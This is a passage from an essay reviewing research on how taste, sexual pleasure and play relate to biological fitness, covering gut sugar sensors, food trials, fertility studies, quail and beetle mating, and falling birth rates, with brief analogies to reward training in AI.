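Selection can therefore make taste match diet again, but the changes in cats and hummingbirds happened millions of years ago. Chemists discovered saccharin, the first artificial sweetener, in 1879, about six human generations ago. For anything that new, an animal has to rely on whatever corrections it already has.

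### What the gut adds

One of those corrections begins after the animal swallows. In *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice without a working copy of *Trpm5*, a gene that taste cells need to pass on a sweet signal. In short tests, these mice showed no preference for sugar water. In separate sessions, the researchers then gave them sugar water at a spout on one side of the cage and plain water at a spout on the other. When both spouts later held plain water, the mice drank more from the side where the sugar had been. Sucralose, a sweetener without usable calories, had no such effect. Sugar also raised dopamine in the mice's brains even though they couldn't taste it.

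*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a similar test in which researchers also destroyed one group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control appetite. Among mice that could not taste sweetness, those with these cells intact showed a 70 to 79% preference for the sugar side, while those without them showed no preference (50%).

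In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, Tan, Sisto and colleagues (2020) offered ordinary mice a choice between sugar and the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths the mice at first found about equally attractive. Within two days the mice were drinking almost only sugar. When glucose binds to SGLT1, a protein that carries it through the gut wall, a signal travels up the vagus nerve to the brainstem. Acesulfame K does not bind to SGLT1. When the researchers silenced the brainstem cells that receive the signal, the mice no longer developed a preference for sugar.

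*The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) identified cells in the gut lining that send the vagus nerve different chemical signals for sugar and for the sweetener sucralose. Mice stopped preferring sugar to sucralose when the researchers used light to switch these cells off.

The forager in the six-food example had nothing like this. A mouse in the same position would learn within days to choose a food other than the sweetest.

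But the gut's signal is also a proxy. Tan and colleagues gave mice a modified glucose that binds to SGLT1 but can't be burned by the body, and the mice came to prefer that as well. The sensor responds to the sugar molecule, not to the energy the animal gets from it. Fat has its own gut signals, and they don't measure calories either. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice that at first preferred acesulfame K were drinking almost only fat emulsion after 48 hours, and they made the same switch when the alternative was sugar with equal calories.

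All these experiments measure which bottle a mouse goes to, so they are evidence about wanting. They don't show whether sugar comes to taste any better.

### Pleasure that depends on need

The gut signal teaches an animal which foods are worth having, while a different correction adjusts the pleasure to how much the animal already has. In *Physiological Role of Pleasure* (1971), the physiologist Michel Cabanac reported that fasting volunteers kept enjoying sweet solutions as long as they spat them out. If they swallowed glucose, the same solutions became unpleasant within the hour. The effect also occurred when the glucose went into the stomach through a tube. Cool water on the hand was pleasant to a person who was too hot and unpleasant to one who was too cold. Cabanac named this change in pleasure *alliesthesia*, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation".

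Through alliesthesia, the pleasure of a food weakens as the need for it is met, which keeps pleasure tied to fitness. An animal with a fixed liking for sugar would have the same reason to eat its twentieth mouthful as its first. Reward training usually gives an AI model no counterpart to being full. The body also begins to suppress appetite before it has absorbed any food. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* found that the sweet taste that draws a mouse to sugar also activates brainstem cells that suppress its appetite. Sucralose activates these cells about as well as glucose when the mouse drinks it, but not when it goes directly into the stomach.

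Need can also turn dislike into wanting, as Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, their rats received a squirt of salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, in the mouth. The rats soon began to turn away from that lever and retreat towards the far wall. They approached and nibbled a different lever that came with sugar.

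The researchers then gave the rats drugs that induce a state of dangerous salt deficiency. The rats had eaten ordinary laboratory food all their lives and had never been in that state. When the salt lever next appeared, without any salt, they went straight to it and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever.

Simple temporal difference learning can't produce this behavior. The salt lever's learned value should have been strongly negative, and the rats had tasted nothing new that could raise it. Their brains must have combined a memory of what the lever led to with their body's current state. They couldn't have learned during their lives that salt would be good for them, so they inherited that part of the response. The wanting also came before the liking, since the rats pursued the lever before they had ever enjoyed the taste of salt.

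### Sweetness without sugar

Artificial sweeteners separate sweetness from energy more completely than any natural food does, which is why sucralose comes up in arguments about AI. People who use them might lose the ability to judge what they have eaten. Nummenmaa and van Dillen suggest that this could explain why replacing sugar with sweeteners is sometimes associated with weight gain, since a sweet taste would no longer predict calories.

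A brain study gives some support to the idea. In *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation in individuals across varying body weights*, Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025) gave 75 adults drinks of sucralose, sugar and water on separate days. After sucralose, participants had more blood flow in the hypothalamus and felt hungrier than after sugar, but they were no hungrier than after water. The simplest reading is that sucralose failed to satisfy their hunger rather than increasing it.

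Longer trials suggest the opposite. *Health effects of the use of non-sugar sweeteners* (Rios-Leyvraz and Montez, 2022), a review for the World Health Organization, found that people assigned to use sweeteners ended up about 0.7 kg lighter on average than those in comparison groups. The association with weight gain comes from observational studies, and people who are already gaining weight have a reason to switch to diet drinks. The SWEET study, a European trial published in 2025, followed 341 adults who were trying to keep off weight they had just lost. After a year, those who could replace sugary products with ones containing sweeteners had kept off about 1.6 kg more.

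Sweeteners thus clearly provide a proxy without its target, but the harm people expect from this is hard to find. The later signals seem to be part of the reason. Someone who drinks a diet cola gets the sweetness, stays about as hungry as before, and eats something else. A few missing calories may even help in a country with plenty of food, though a forager close to starvation would be wasting time on the same drink.

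### Food that gets past the checks

Sweet, fatty, high-calorie food is a harder test, because the tongue and the gut both respond to real nutrients and only the adjustment for need can stop the animal from overeating. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, normal female mice on a high-fat diet ate 16 kcal a day, and 18 when they could also have chocolate. Mice without *Trpm5* ate 13 kcal either way, because they ate less of the other food when they ate chocolate. Normal taste seems to have kept the mice eating after they would otherwise have stopped, though *Trpm5* is also active outside the tongue, so its loss may have affected more than taste.

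The best-known human experiment is in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks and got each of two diets for two weeks, in random order. One was ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make largely from refined ingredients and additives. The other was minimally processed food, such as fresh vegetables, plain meat and grains. The meals offered on both diets had the same total calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked.

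Participants ate about 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed.

The volunteers in Hall's trial rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so the trial doesn't show that ultra-processed food is a supernormal stimulus for liking, though people often describe the result as pleasure leading appetite astray. The volunteers ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per gram, so they could take in more calories before signals of fullness stopped them.

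*Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable and not significantly related to adiposity in humans* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, also counts against a simple account of reward. The researchers scanned 50 adults before and after they drank a milkshake high in fat and sugar. They found no significant average rise in dopamine, and the response was not significantly related to body fat. The method can miss small changes, so the result mainly rules out the kind of surge that some addictive drugs produce.

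The effect of processing depends on the diet. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 55 overweight adults in England spent eight weeks on each kind of food. Both diets were designed to meet official nutritional advice. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. The difference is in the same direction as Hall's, but here people lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet.

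### Counting children

Obesity, diabetes and tooth decay show that our taste for energy can damage health, but they don't show that it no longer serves fitness. Confusing the two is the most common mistake writers make here. Fitness depends on passing on copies of genes, and a heart attack at 65 comes after nearly all of a person's reproduction. Tooth decay is an even worse guide to fitness. Archaeologists find more of it in early farmers than in the foragers before them, yet farming populations grew faster.

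Measuring fitness requires counting offspring. Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) point out in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* that where few infants die, a person's number of children is a very close approximation to fitness. This count leaves out help given to other relatives, but it is a far better measure of fitness than a blood test.

Whether heavier people have fewer children seems to depend on when researchers weigh them. Most studies use body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Three large Nordic studies used measurements from before people had children:

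- Barclay and Kolk (2019), in *The Influence of Health in Early Adulthood on Male Fertility*, followed 405,427 Swedish men from their military medical examination to at least age 40.
- Pedersen, Aarestrup and colleagues (2026), in *Early Life BMI Trajectories and Associations With Childbirth and Infertility Among Women*, followed 60,864 Danish women whose schools had measured them as girls.
- Laru, Nedelec and colleagues (2021), in *BMI in childhood and adolescence is associated with impaired reproductive function*, followed 4,382 Finnish women, all of whom had tried to become pregnant.

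Two other studies measured people later. *Associations between health behaviours, fertility and reproductive outcomes* (Wootton, Lawn and colleagues, 2023) used a Norwegian survey of couples expecting a child, which leaves out anyone who never had one. *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans* (Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2018) used UK Biobank, a medical database of British volunteers, and included only women over 45 and men over 50.

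| Study | Age or time at which weight was recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barclay and Kolk | 17–20 | Obese men almost twice as likely to be childless as men of normal weight |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6–15 | Among women still childless at 30–34, rate of first births 42% lower after childhood obesity |
| Laru and colleagues | 11–15 | Odds of childlessness 1.77 times as high after obesity |
| Wootton and colleagues | Around the start of a pregnancy | 0.004 fewer children per BMI unit in women, 0.006 fewer in men |
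| Sanjak and colleagues | Middle age or later | More children with higher BMI; genetic correlation 0.10 in women, 0.31 in men |

The British result has the opposite sign from the others, perhaps partly because having children makes people heavier. *The causal effect of number of children on later-life overweight and obesity* explains that women often keep some of the weight they gain in each pregnancy. Pregnancy can't be the whole explanation, because Bakhshi, Eshraghian and colleagues (2008) found in *The positive association between number of children and obesity* that fathers of larger families in Iran were also more often obese.

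Genetic data partly avoid this problem, because parenthood doesn't change a person's genes. Sanjak and colleagues found a genetic correlation between BMI and number of children, meaning that variants associated with a higher BMI also tend to be associated with more children, clearly in men and less certainly in women. This doesn't mean that higher weight leads to more children. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, found in the same database that variants associated with less education and lower earnings are also associated with more children. If some of these variants are also associated with higher weight, weight and family size will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

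Wootton and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of weight by using only genetic variants with well-established links to BMI. In UK Biobank, they estimated 0.014 fewer children for each step up in genetically predicted BMI, with a margin of error from 0.054 fewer to 0.027 more, which is compatible with no effect. However, the method assumes that the number of children changes linearly with BMI, so it would miss a reduction in family size that occurs only among very heavy people.

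The Nordic studies are mostly about that extreme. In the Danish study, 68.9% of women with childhood obesity had given birth, compared with 79.9% of those with average weight. This gap is partly due to the obese group being born later and having had less time to have children, but the gap in age-by-age rates, which allow for this, widened from the late twenties onwards. In Sweden, the pattern was at least as strong when brothers were compared, so differences between families don't explain it.

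Much of the loss may come from the difficulty of finding a partner. Pedersen and colleagues found no higher rate of diagnosed infertility in women who had been obese as girls. According to *Weight status at age 18 influences marriage prospects*, Swedish men who were obese at 18 were half as likely as men of normal weight to be married at 40. But marriage doesn't explain all of the loss, since obesity was also associated with fewer births among married Danish women and fewer children among married Swedish men. If part of the loss depends on how other people treat fat people, the same appetite could lead to a smaller loss in a society that treated them differently.

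In *Effect of ultra-processed food consumption on male reproductive and metabolic health*, Preston, Iversen and colleagues (2025) gave 43 young men three weeks of ultra-processed food and three weeks of minimally processed food with the same calories. On the ultra-processed diet, the men gained about a kilogram more fat and had less of a hormone that supports sperm production. Their sperm also tended to move less well, but that difference could have been due to chance. The trial was much too short to show whether any of these changes would lead to fewer children.

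Where food is scarce, the old connection between energy and fitness still seems to hold. *Evolutionary fitness as a function of pubertal age* compared 22 societies that live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, and found that average adult weight correlated with reproductive fitness at about 0.7. However, these societies differ in much besides food, and BMI showed no such relation.

In rich countries, then, an appetite strong enough to make a child obese probably reduces the number of children they later have. For more ordinary appetites, the effect on fertility is close to zero or unknown. Sanjak and colleagues could not determine the shape of the curve relating BMI to fertility, because in women the fitted curve bent one way when they analysed BMI alone and the other way when they accounted for other traits.

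None of these studies recorded how much people liked sweet food or how hard they tried to get it. Body mass also reflects income, exercise, illness and metabolism, and many people who like sweet food stay thin. Taste can lead people to eat in ways that shorten their lives, but we do not know whether people with the strongest taste for sugar now leave fewer descendants than others.

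## Sexual pleasure and reproduction

Sexual pleasure is much more closely tied to fitness than a taste for sugar is. Mammals and birds have to mate to produce young, so biologists can count fertilised eggs, and human birth records go back centuries. Those records show a steep fall in births among people who still enjoy sex. The sex drive explains less of this fall than writers on AI suppose, though they often cite the fall as the clearest case of a proxy failing.

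### When mating is a reward

Mating isn't always pleasant for a female rat. In an ordinary laboratory cage she can't get away from the male, and after enough contact she starts to reject or attack him. In the 1980s Mary Erskine divided the cage with a partition that had a hole big enough for the female but too small for the male, so the female could leave and come back when she liked. She left more often after a penetration than after a mount without penetration, and most often after an ejaculation.

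*Being friendly* (Ventura-Aquino and Paredes, 2023) describes how researchers test whether such mating is rewarding. They first let a female explore a box with two different compartments and note which she prefers. On some days they put her in the preferred compartment without letting her mate. On the days between, she mates in another cage and goes straight into the compartment she likes less. After three sessions of each kind, she chooses freely again. Females that mated at their own pace now spend more time in the compartment they initially liked less, and a small dose of morphine produces a shift of about the same size.

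The female needs about ten penetrations for this effect, but the male doesn't have to ejaculate, so she can get the reward with no chance of pregnancy.

Timing seems to be the important factor. In one experiment, researchers took the male away after each penetration for about as long as a female would have stayed away herself. The females came to prefer the compartment even though they had not controlled the timing. Another laboratory found a preference without any pacing, but it used a different strain of rat and males that ejaculated sooner, which gave the females longer rests.

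Naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, prevents the preference in both sexes. *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* (Quintana, Mac Cionnaith and Pfaus, 2022) reports that a dopamine blocker did not prevent it in males. This fits the evidence that opioids can increase liking for sugar while dopamine mainly affects wanting. But the test records where a rat goes, so it measures liking only indirectly.

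Researchers separated ejaculation from the rest of mating in fruit flies by using light to activate neurons that make males ejaculate. The males chose to stay in the zone where this happened, and they came to prefer a smell that had accompanied it. Repeated activation also made them drink less alcohol, as successful mating does. The ejaculation was rewarding even though it could not fertilise any eggs.

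### Learned desires

Evolution made sex rewarding, but learning strongly influences what an animal finds attractive. James Pfaus, Tod Kippin and colleagues let male rats mate with receptive females that smelled of almond and also placed them with unreceptive females that did not. When the males later had a choice of two receptive females, one scented and one unscented, they ejaculated preferentially with the scented one. Males trained with the reverse pairing preferred the unscented female, and males for which the smell was unrelated to receptivity had no preference. The males learned the preference only if the smell was present just after ejaculation, while they were resting. They even learned to prefer cadaverine, a chemical from rotting flesh that rats normally avoid.

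Rats can also learn sexual preferences through touch and sight. *Hearing, touching, and multisensory integration during mate choice* (Quintana, 2022) describes male rats that mated with females wearing small jackets. After 14 sessions, the males preferred females in jackets to females without them. Males given naloxone before each session preferred females without jackets. In another experiment, the males wore the jackets themselves during their first ten sexual experiences, and fewer of them later mated to ejaculation with the jacket off.

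Michael Domjan and colleagues took this further with Japanese quail. They let males copulate with a stuffed female before meeting a live one. Over successive sessions, the researchers covered more of the stuffed bird with terrycloth until no part of it was visible, and the males still grabbed and mounted it. In a later study, males that had come to copulate with a cloth object kept doing so after it stopped leading to a female.

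This looks like a proxy that no longer tracks its target. Researchers can check this directly in quail by counting the eggs a male fertilises. *Learning in intimate connections* (Domjan, Mahometa and Matthews, 2012) describes the usual method. Researchers house the females alone for about two weeks, until no stored sperm is left, and then allow a single mating session of about five minutes. They collect each female's eggs for ten days and examine them for signs of fertilisation.

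Most of their experiments tested a signal, such as a green light or a particular cage, that had come before mating during training. These signals raised fertilisation considerably. In one experiment, each female mated with two males 15 minutes apart, and only one male received a signal. Of 78 eggs, 39 contained embryos, and DNA tests showed that the males that received the signal had fathered 28 of the embryos.

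A signal also helped males that mated with two females within minutes:

| | First female's eggs fertilised | Second female's eggs fertilised |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 24% | 6% |
| Signal before the first female | 41% | 5% |
| Signal before the second female | 23% | 27% |

Earlier work had shown that males release more sperm when a signal leads them to expect a female. An animal that learns such cues can therefore have more offspring than one that cannot learn them.

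In *Sexual Fetishism in a Quail (Coturnix japonica) Model System*, Çetinkaya and Domjan (2006) trained male quail with a cloth object, and about half came to copulate with it. They then gave each male a live female, with the object in view for 30 seconds beforehand and throughout the mating. The males that copulated with the cloth took longer to make contact with the female and mated less efficiently, but they fertilised a greater proportion of her eggs than the other males did.

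I wouldn't conclude from this that a fetish helps a quail reproduce. The males' own behaviour determined which group they were in, so those that mounted the cloth may already have been more fertile or more easily aroused. The experimenters also supplied a female within half a minute, whereas a wild male that spent its time mounting an object might never meet one. The result does show that we have to count offspring to know how a sexual behaviour affects reproduction, however odd or pointless the behaviour looks.

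The blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) compares human fetishes to a trained system generalising wrongly from its rewards, much as an AI model might keep a quirk that training happened to reward. The quail support the first half of the comparison, since their desire spread to something useless, but this doesn't show whether they had fewer offspring as a result.

### Beetles and beer bottles

Some animals inherit their sexual cues instead of learning them, so a new object can attract them without training. In Western Australia, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded short brown beer bottles, called stubbies. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), they then laid four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed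 it. One male they found stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

According to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, the females of this beetle are larger than the males and can't fly. To find a mate, a flying male therefore has to spot a big, shiny brown object on the ground, and a bottle is bigger and shinier than any female. The bottle is a supernormal stimulus for sex, as ice cream is for taste.

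Recent experiments on a related species support the role of shininess. Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, hung glossy and matte blue traps near trees where the beetles gathered. On sunny days, they estimated a 51% chance that a glossy trap would catch a male, against 14% for a matte one. Total catches were much closer, at 62 beetles in glossy traps and 54 in matte ones. Glossy model beetles also drew about twice as many visitors as matte ones. But once a beetle had arrived, gloss made no difference to whether it tried to mate, so gloss may better explain why males fly to a bottle than why they stay.

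Nobody has counted the offspring these males lost. A male fathers nothing while he is on a bottle, and ants may kill him, but the population's loss depends on how many bottles there are and how many other males are free to mate. So although the case is good evidence that an inherited cue can misfire, it tells us little about how much such misfires reduce fitness.

### Sex that cannot lead to conception

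Sex that cannot lead to conception can sometimes be useful, unlike a beetle's attempt to mate with a bottle. *Primate Sex and Its Role in Pleasure, Dominance and Communication* lists sex during pregnancy, same-sex encounters and masturbation among the widespread sexual behaviours that cannot produce young. *The evolution of same-sex sexual behaviour in mammals* links same-sex behaviour to social life. It seems to help female bonobos reconcile after conflicts and to strengthen alliances among male dolphins. But in feral cats it appears to result from mistaken identity, and in some deer it appears to be a side effect of excitement.

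Biologists are similarly divided over masturbation. In *The evolution of masturbation is associated with postcopulatory selection and pathogen avoidance*, Brindle, Ferguson-Gow and colleagues (2023) contrast the view that it is a by-product of high arousal with the possibility that it benefits primates by improving the chances of fertilisation or flushing infections from the genital tract. *The Evolution of Masturbation in Birds* (2026) describes its function in birds as still poorly understood.

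We can't tell which of these acts serve fitness just from knowing that they produce no young. A bonobo that uses them to keep her allies, for instance, may raise more young as a result.

Women's orgasm is the hardest case to explain, because a woman can conceive without it. For centuries physicians thought pleasure helped to release the egg, partly because they knew rabbits ovulate after mating. In 1843 Theodor Bischoff reported that a dog had ovulated without mating, and biologists have needed another explanation ever since. Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa (2022), in *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology*, trace the explanations biologists have proposed.

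According to the by-product view, developed by Donald Symons, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Lloyd, women have orgasms for the same reason that men have nipples. Embryos of both sexes start from the same structures, so selection for orgasm in males, where it accompanies ejaculation, also produced the capacity in females. Critics reply that female orgasm is too complex and intense for a trait without a function. They add that if the by-product view were right, the same genes should influence variation in orgasm in both sexes, and they don't seem to.

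David Puts and colleagues argue that female orgasm is an adaptation that makes fertilisation more likely with men whose genes would benefit the children. *No direct relationship between human female orgasm rate and number of offspring* (Zietsch and Santtila, 2013) studied more than 8,000 female twins and siblings and found no genetic correlation between how often women had orgasms and how many children they had. This counts against a large effect today, but it is weaker evidence about the past, because contraception would hide a difference in fertility that once mattered.

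Mihaela Pavličev and Günter Wagner proposed that female orgasm descends from the reflex that triggers ovulation in rabbits and cats. On their account, our ancestors had this reflex and kept some of it after they began to ovulate on a regular cycle. In *An experimental test of the ovulatory homolog model of female orgasm* (2019), Pavličev, Zupan and colleagues tested the idea with fluoxetine (Prozac), an antidepressant that often inhibits orgasm in people. If the two reflexes are related, the drug should also inhibit ovulation in rabbits.

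After two weeks of daily fluoxetine, rabbits had 30% fewer ovulations after mating than untreated ones. The researchers then triggered ovulation directly in other rabbits with a hormone injection. In these rabbits, fluoxetine lowered ovulation by only 8%, which could easily be chance, so the drug had probably acted on the brain and not on the ovaries.

The experiment used only 12 treated rabbits and 9 controls. Neuroskeptic, in *A Frank Look at Female Orgasms and Rabbits*, points out that the lower dose had the larger effect and that the researchers found no fluoxetine in the rabbits' blood at the end. Julie Bakker, who studies ovulation in ferrets, called a 30% reduction marginal in Scientific American's *Can Rabbits Help Unravel the Mystery of Female Orgasm?* (2019). Even a much larger effect could arise because two unrelated reflexes both depend on serotonin, the chemical messenger that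 fluoxetine acts on.

If either the by-product view or Pavličev and Wagner's view is right, a pleasure can last for millions of years without improving fitness in the sex that has it, as long as it does little harm.

### Contraception and the fall in births

Contraception is the most common example in arguments about AI. Unlike a beetle that mistakes a bottle for a mate, a couple using a condom know what they are doing. Astral Codex Ten describes contraception as a major failure of evolution's attempt to align us with its goal, and as "a big part" of why couples in rich countries now have about 1.5 children instead of the eight or more of pioneer times.

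The world's total fertility rate has fallen to about 2.3 children per woman, from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1950s, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a given year's birth rates. In more than half of all countries it is below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. South Korea's national statistics office reported a rate of 0.75 for 2024.

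The fall in fitness is smaller than the fall in births. For most of history about half of all children died before adulthood, and populations grew so slowly that the average woman can't have had many more than two children who lived to become parents. Today nearly every child in a rich country survives, so the number of surviving children per woman has typically fallen from a little over two to about 1.5. But healthy couples with plenty of food could now raise far more children than they do.

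For *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies* (1993), Daniel Pérusse asked men in Quebec about their sex lives and estimated how many conceptions would have followed without contraception. Men of higher social status had many more of these potential conceptions, and status explained as much as 62% of the variation. Yet they had no more children than other men. Pérusse concluded that they would have had more if not for contraception and monogamy.

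Men may exaggerate in such surveys, and in some modern populations men with higher status do have more children. Rosemary Hopcroft's *Sex, Status, and Reproductive Success in the Contemporary United States* (2006) found that American men with high incomes reported more sex and more biological children than men with low incomes. Still, for couples who use reliable contraception, sexual pleasure is decoupled from fitness, because more sex brings almost no more children.

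It doesn't follow that the sex drive caused the fall in births. Having descendants involves at least three drives: to have sex, to have children, and to look after children once they are born. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats sex and contact with offspring as separate rewards. An animal that wants sex and cares for any young that result can reproduce without wanting them in advance. If pleasure only has to make up for what an animal would otherwise overlook, as Samuelson and Swinkels argue, our ancestors were under little selection pressure to develop a strong wish for many children.

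The sex drive still leads to many pregnancies. Jonathan Bearak and colleagues estimated in 2020 that nearly half of all pregnancies worldwide were unintended, and that about six in ten of those ended in abortion. American women had about seven children each in 1800 but only a little over two by the 1930s, decades before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Couples limited births largely through older methods such as withdrawal and abstinence, giving up some sexual pleasure to have fewer children. Americans had sex somewhat less often in the early 2010s than in the late 1990s, but that change came far too late to explain the main decline in fertility.

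The number of children people want explains much more. Lant Pritchett's *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994) found that differences in the number women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries. The result held when Pritchett allowed for the possibility that mothers claim to have wanted the children they already had, and for the possibility that access to contraception changes how many children women want.

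People still want children. Parents have had more than ten million babies through IVF, which is expensive, often unpleasant and gives no sexual pleasure. Europeans still tend to name two as the ideal number of children. Many end up with fewer than they wanted, and in a survey of 14 countries that the United Nations Population Fund published in 2025, 39% of people said that money had limited or would limit the size of their family. For most people, though, two or three children are enough to satisfy the wish for them, so they don't try to have as many as possible.

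The drive to care for children shows no sign of weakening. Giulia Dotti Sani and Judith Treas found that mothers in 11 Western countries spent about 54 minutes a day on childcare in 1965 and 104 in 2012, while fathers went from 16 minutes to 59. This drive may even reduce births, if parents have fewer children to do more for each. To test whether having fewer children increases fitness, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) followed about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People who had fewer children had better-educated and richer descendants, but fewer of them, even after several generations.

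The sex drive therefore explains only part of the fall in births. Sex used to produce children whether or not people wanted more of them. Contraception ended that, and family size came to depend on the wish for children, which had never before had to sustain births alone. Of the three drives, this is the one that proved too weak to keep births up, though high costs and the care that parents now put into each child also contributed to the fall.

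### Whether selection will raise births again

If the wish for a large family runs in families, selection should in time make it more common. A child picked at random comes from a larger family than a woman picked at random has, because large families contribute more children. Suppose women have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.6. The average child's mother then has

1.6 + 1.6/1.6 = 2.6 children

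That is one more child than the average woman has. If the heritability of family size is 0.1, a tenth of this difference passes to the next generation, which averages 1.7 children. At that rate, if nothing else changed, fertility would reach 2.1 in about five generations.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this effect into population forecasts in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future* (2019). The United Nations had assumed that fertility in countries where it had already fallen would settle around a long-term level. When Collins and Page assumed that children partly inherit their parents' fertility, they projected that fertility in those countries would rise and that the world's population would grow larger than officially forecast.

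Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in Fertility Across Generations*, reached a less definite answer with a model of culture. In the model, people acquire lifestyles partly from their parents and partly from others, and some lifestyles go with small families. Fertility rises over time because people with high-fertility lifestyles raise more children, who tend to copy them. But fertility can stay low if new lifestyles that reduce births keep appearing quickly enough.

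The genetic evidence allows for a slow rise at most. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants explained about 10% of the variation in number of children among British and Dutch women, with a wide margin of error. When they combined seven populations from different countries and periods in 2017, up to three-quarters of the genetic influence on number of children disappeared. Variants associated with large families in one time and place apparently often aren't in another, so selection may keep changing direction before it has much effect.

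Cultural inheritance has a similar weakness. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg et al., 2022) argues that a high-fertility group can permanently raise average fertility only if enough of its children stay in the group. A group whose women have four children each will not grow if half of them adopt everyone else's habits.

If births recover in this way, sexual pleasure need not have changed. Joseph Rodgers and colleagues (2001) asked Danish twins born in the 1950s how old they were when they first tried to have a child. Genes influenced that age more strongly than the number of children the twins had, and some of the same genes affected both. Selection can act directly on the wish for children where people can choose whether to have them.

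## Play and its later benefits

Play is harder to connect with fitness than taste or sex because any benefit may come years later. Researchers can count a quail's fertilised eggs within days of mating, but a young male dolphin that practises mating with his friends will not be sexually mature until he is 12 to 15 years old. Few field studies have lasted long enough to test for a link between play and fitness.

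### What counts as play

Animals at play often look as if they are fighting, hunting or mating. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria in 2005 for telling the difference, and most researchers now use them. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024), in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, and *Playing it cool*, a study of Tibetan macaques, word them slightly differently, but in substance they are:

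1. The behaviour has little or no use in the situation where it occurs.
2. It is voluntary, and the animal does it for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version, for instance by being exaggerated or incomplete.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way.
5. The animal is relaxed, which *Nature play in early childhood education* explains as well fed, warm and safe.

Two kittens wrestling meet all five criteria for play, but a caged tiger that paces the same path all day fails the fourth. The first criterion rules out only an immediate use, so play can still have benefits later in life.

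In several social mammals, play takes up to 18% of an infant's daily activity and 10% of a juvenile's, according to *Sex-Specific Variation of Social Play in Wild Immature Tibetan Macaques, Macaca thibetana*. If play has benefits, they come too late for a young animal to learn from, so selection had to make play itself rewarding.

### Rats that work for play

Burghardt's second criterion assumes that animals play for the sake of playing, so we need other evidence that play is rewarding. One test is whether an animal will work for it. *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* describes a box divided in two by a clear wall with small holes and an automatic door. One rat has two levers on its side, one of which opens the door to a partner. Young rats learn to press that lever.

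Rats also come to prefer places where they have had company. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, a 2026 study, rats developed a strong preference for a compartment where they had met young rats. In an experiment in *Differences in social interaction- vs. cocaine reward in mouse vs. rat*, nine rats had company in one compartment and cocaine in the other, and later spent about the same time in each. Nine rats are too few to show that the two rewards are equal. Rats that meet in a box sniff and groom each other as well as play, so these preferences may be partly for company rather than play.

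Tickling lets researchers study play more directly. Young rats chase a hand that tickles them and make calls at about 50 kHz, too high for us to hear. Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht (2016) recorded neurons in the part of the rat's cortex that receives touch from the trunk. Most of these neurons fired strongly during tickling, and their responses to tickling predicted their responses when the rat only chased the hand. Electrically stimulating the deeper layers of this area made rats call without being tickled. *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex* (Kaufmann, Brecht and Ishiyama, 2022) found that rats also called and jumped while watching another rat being tickled.

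Rats without a cortex still play, so deeper parts of the brain must be able to drive play. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, studied the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that also helps control attack, escape and calling. When they silenced it with a drug in four rats, the rats called less during tickling and chased the hand less. Tickling on the belly, the strongest kind, still produced some calls, so the rats had not simply lost the ability to call.

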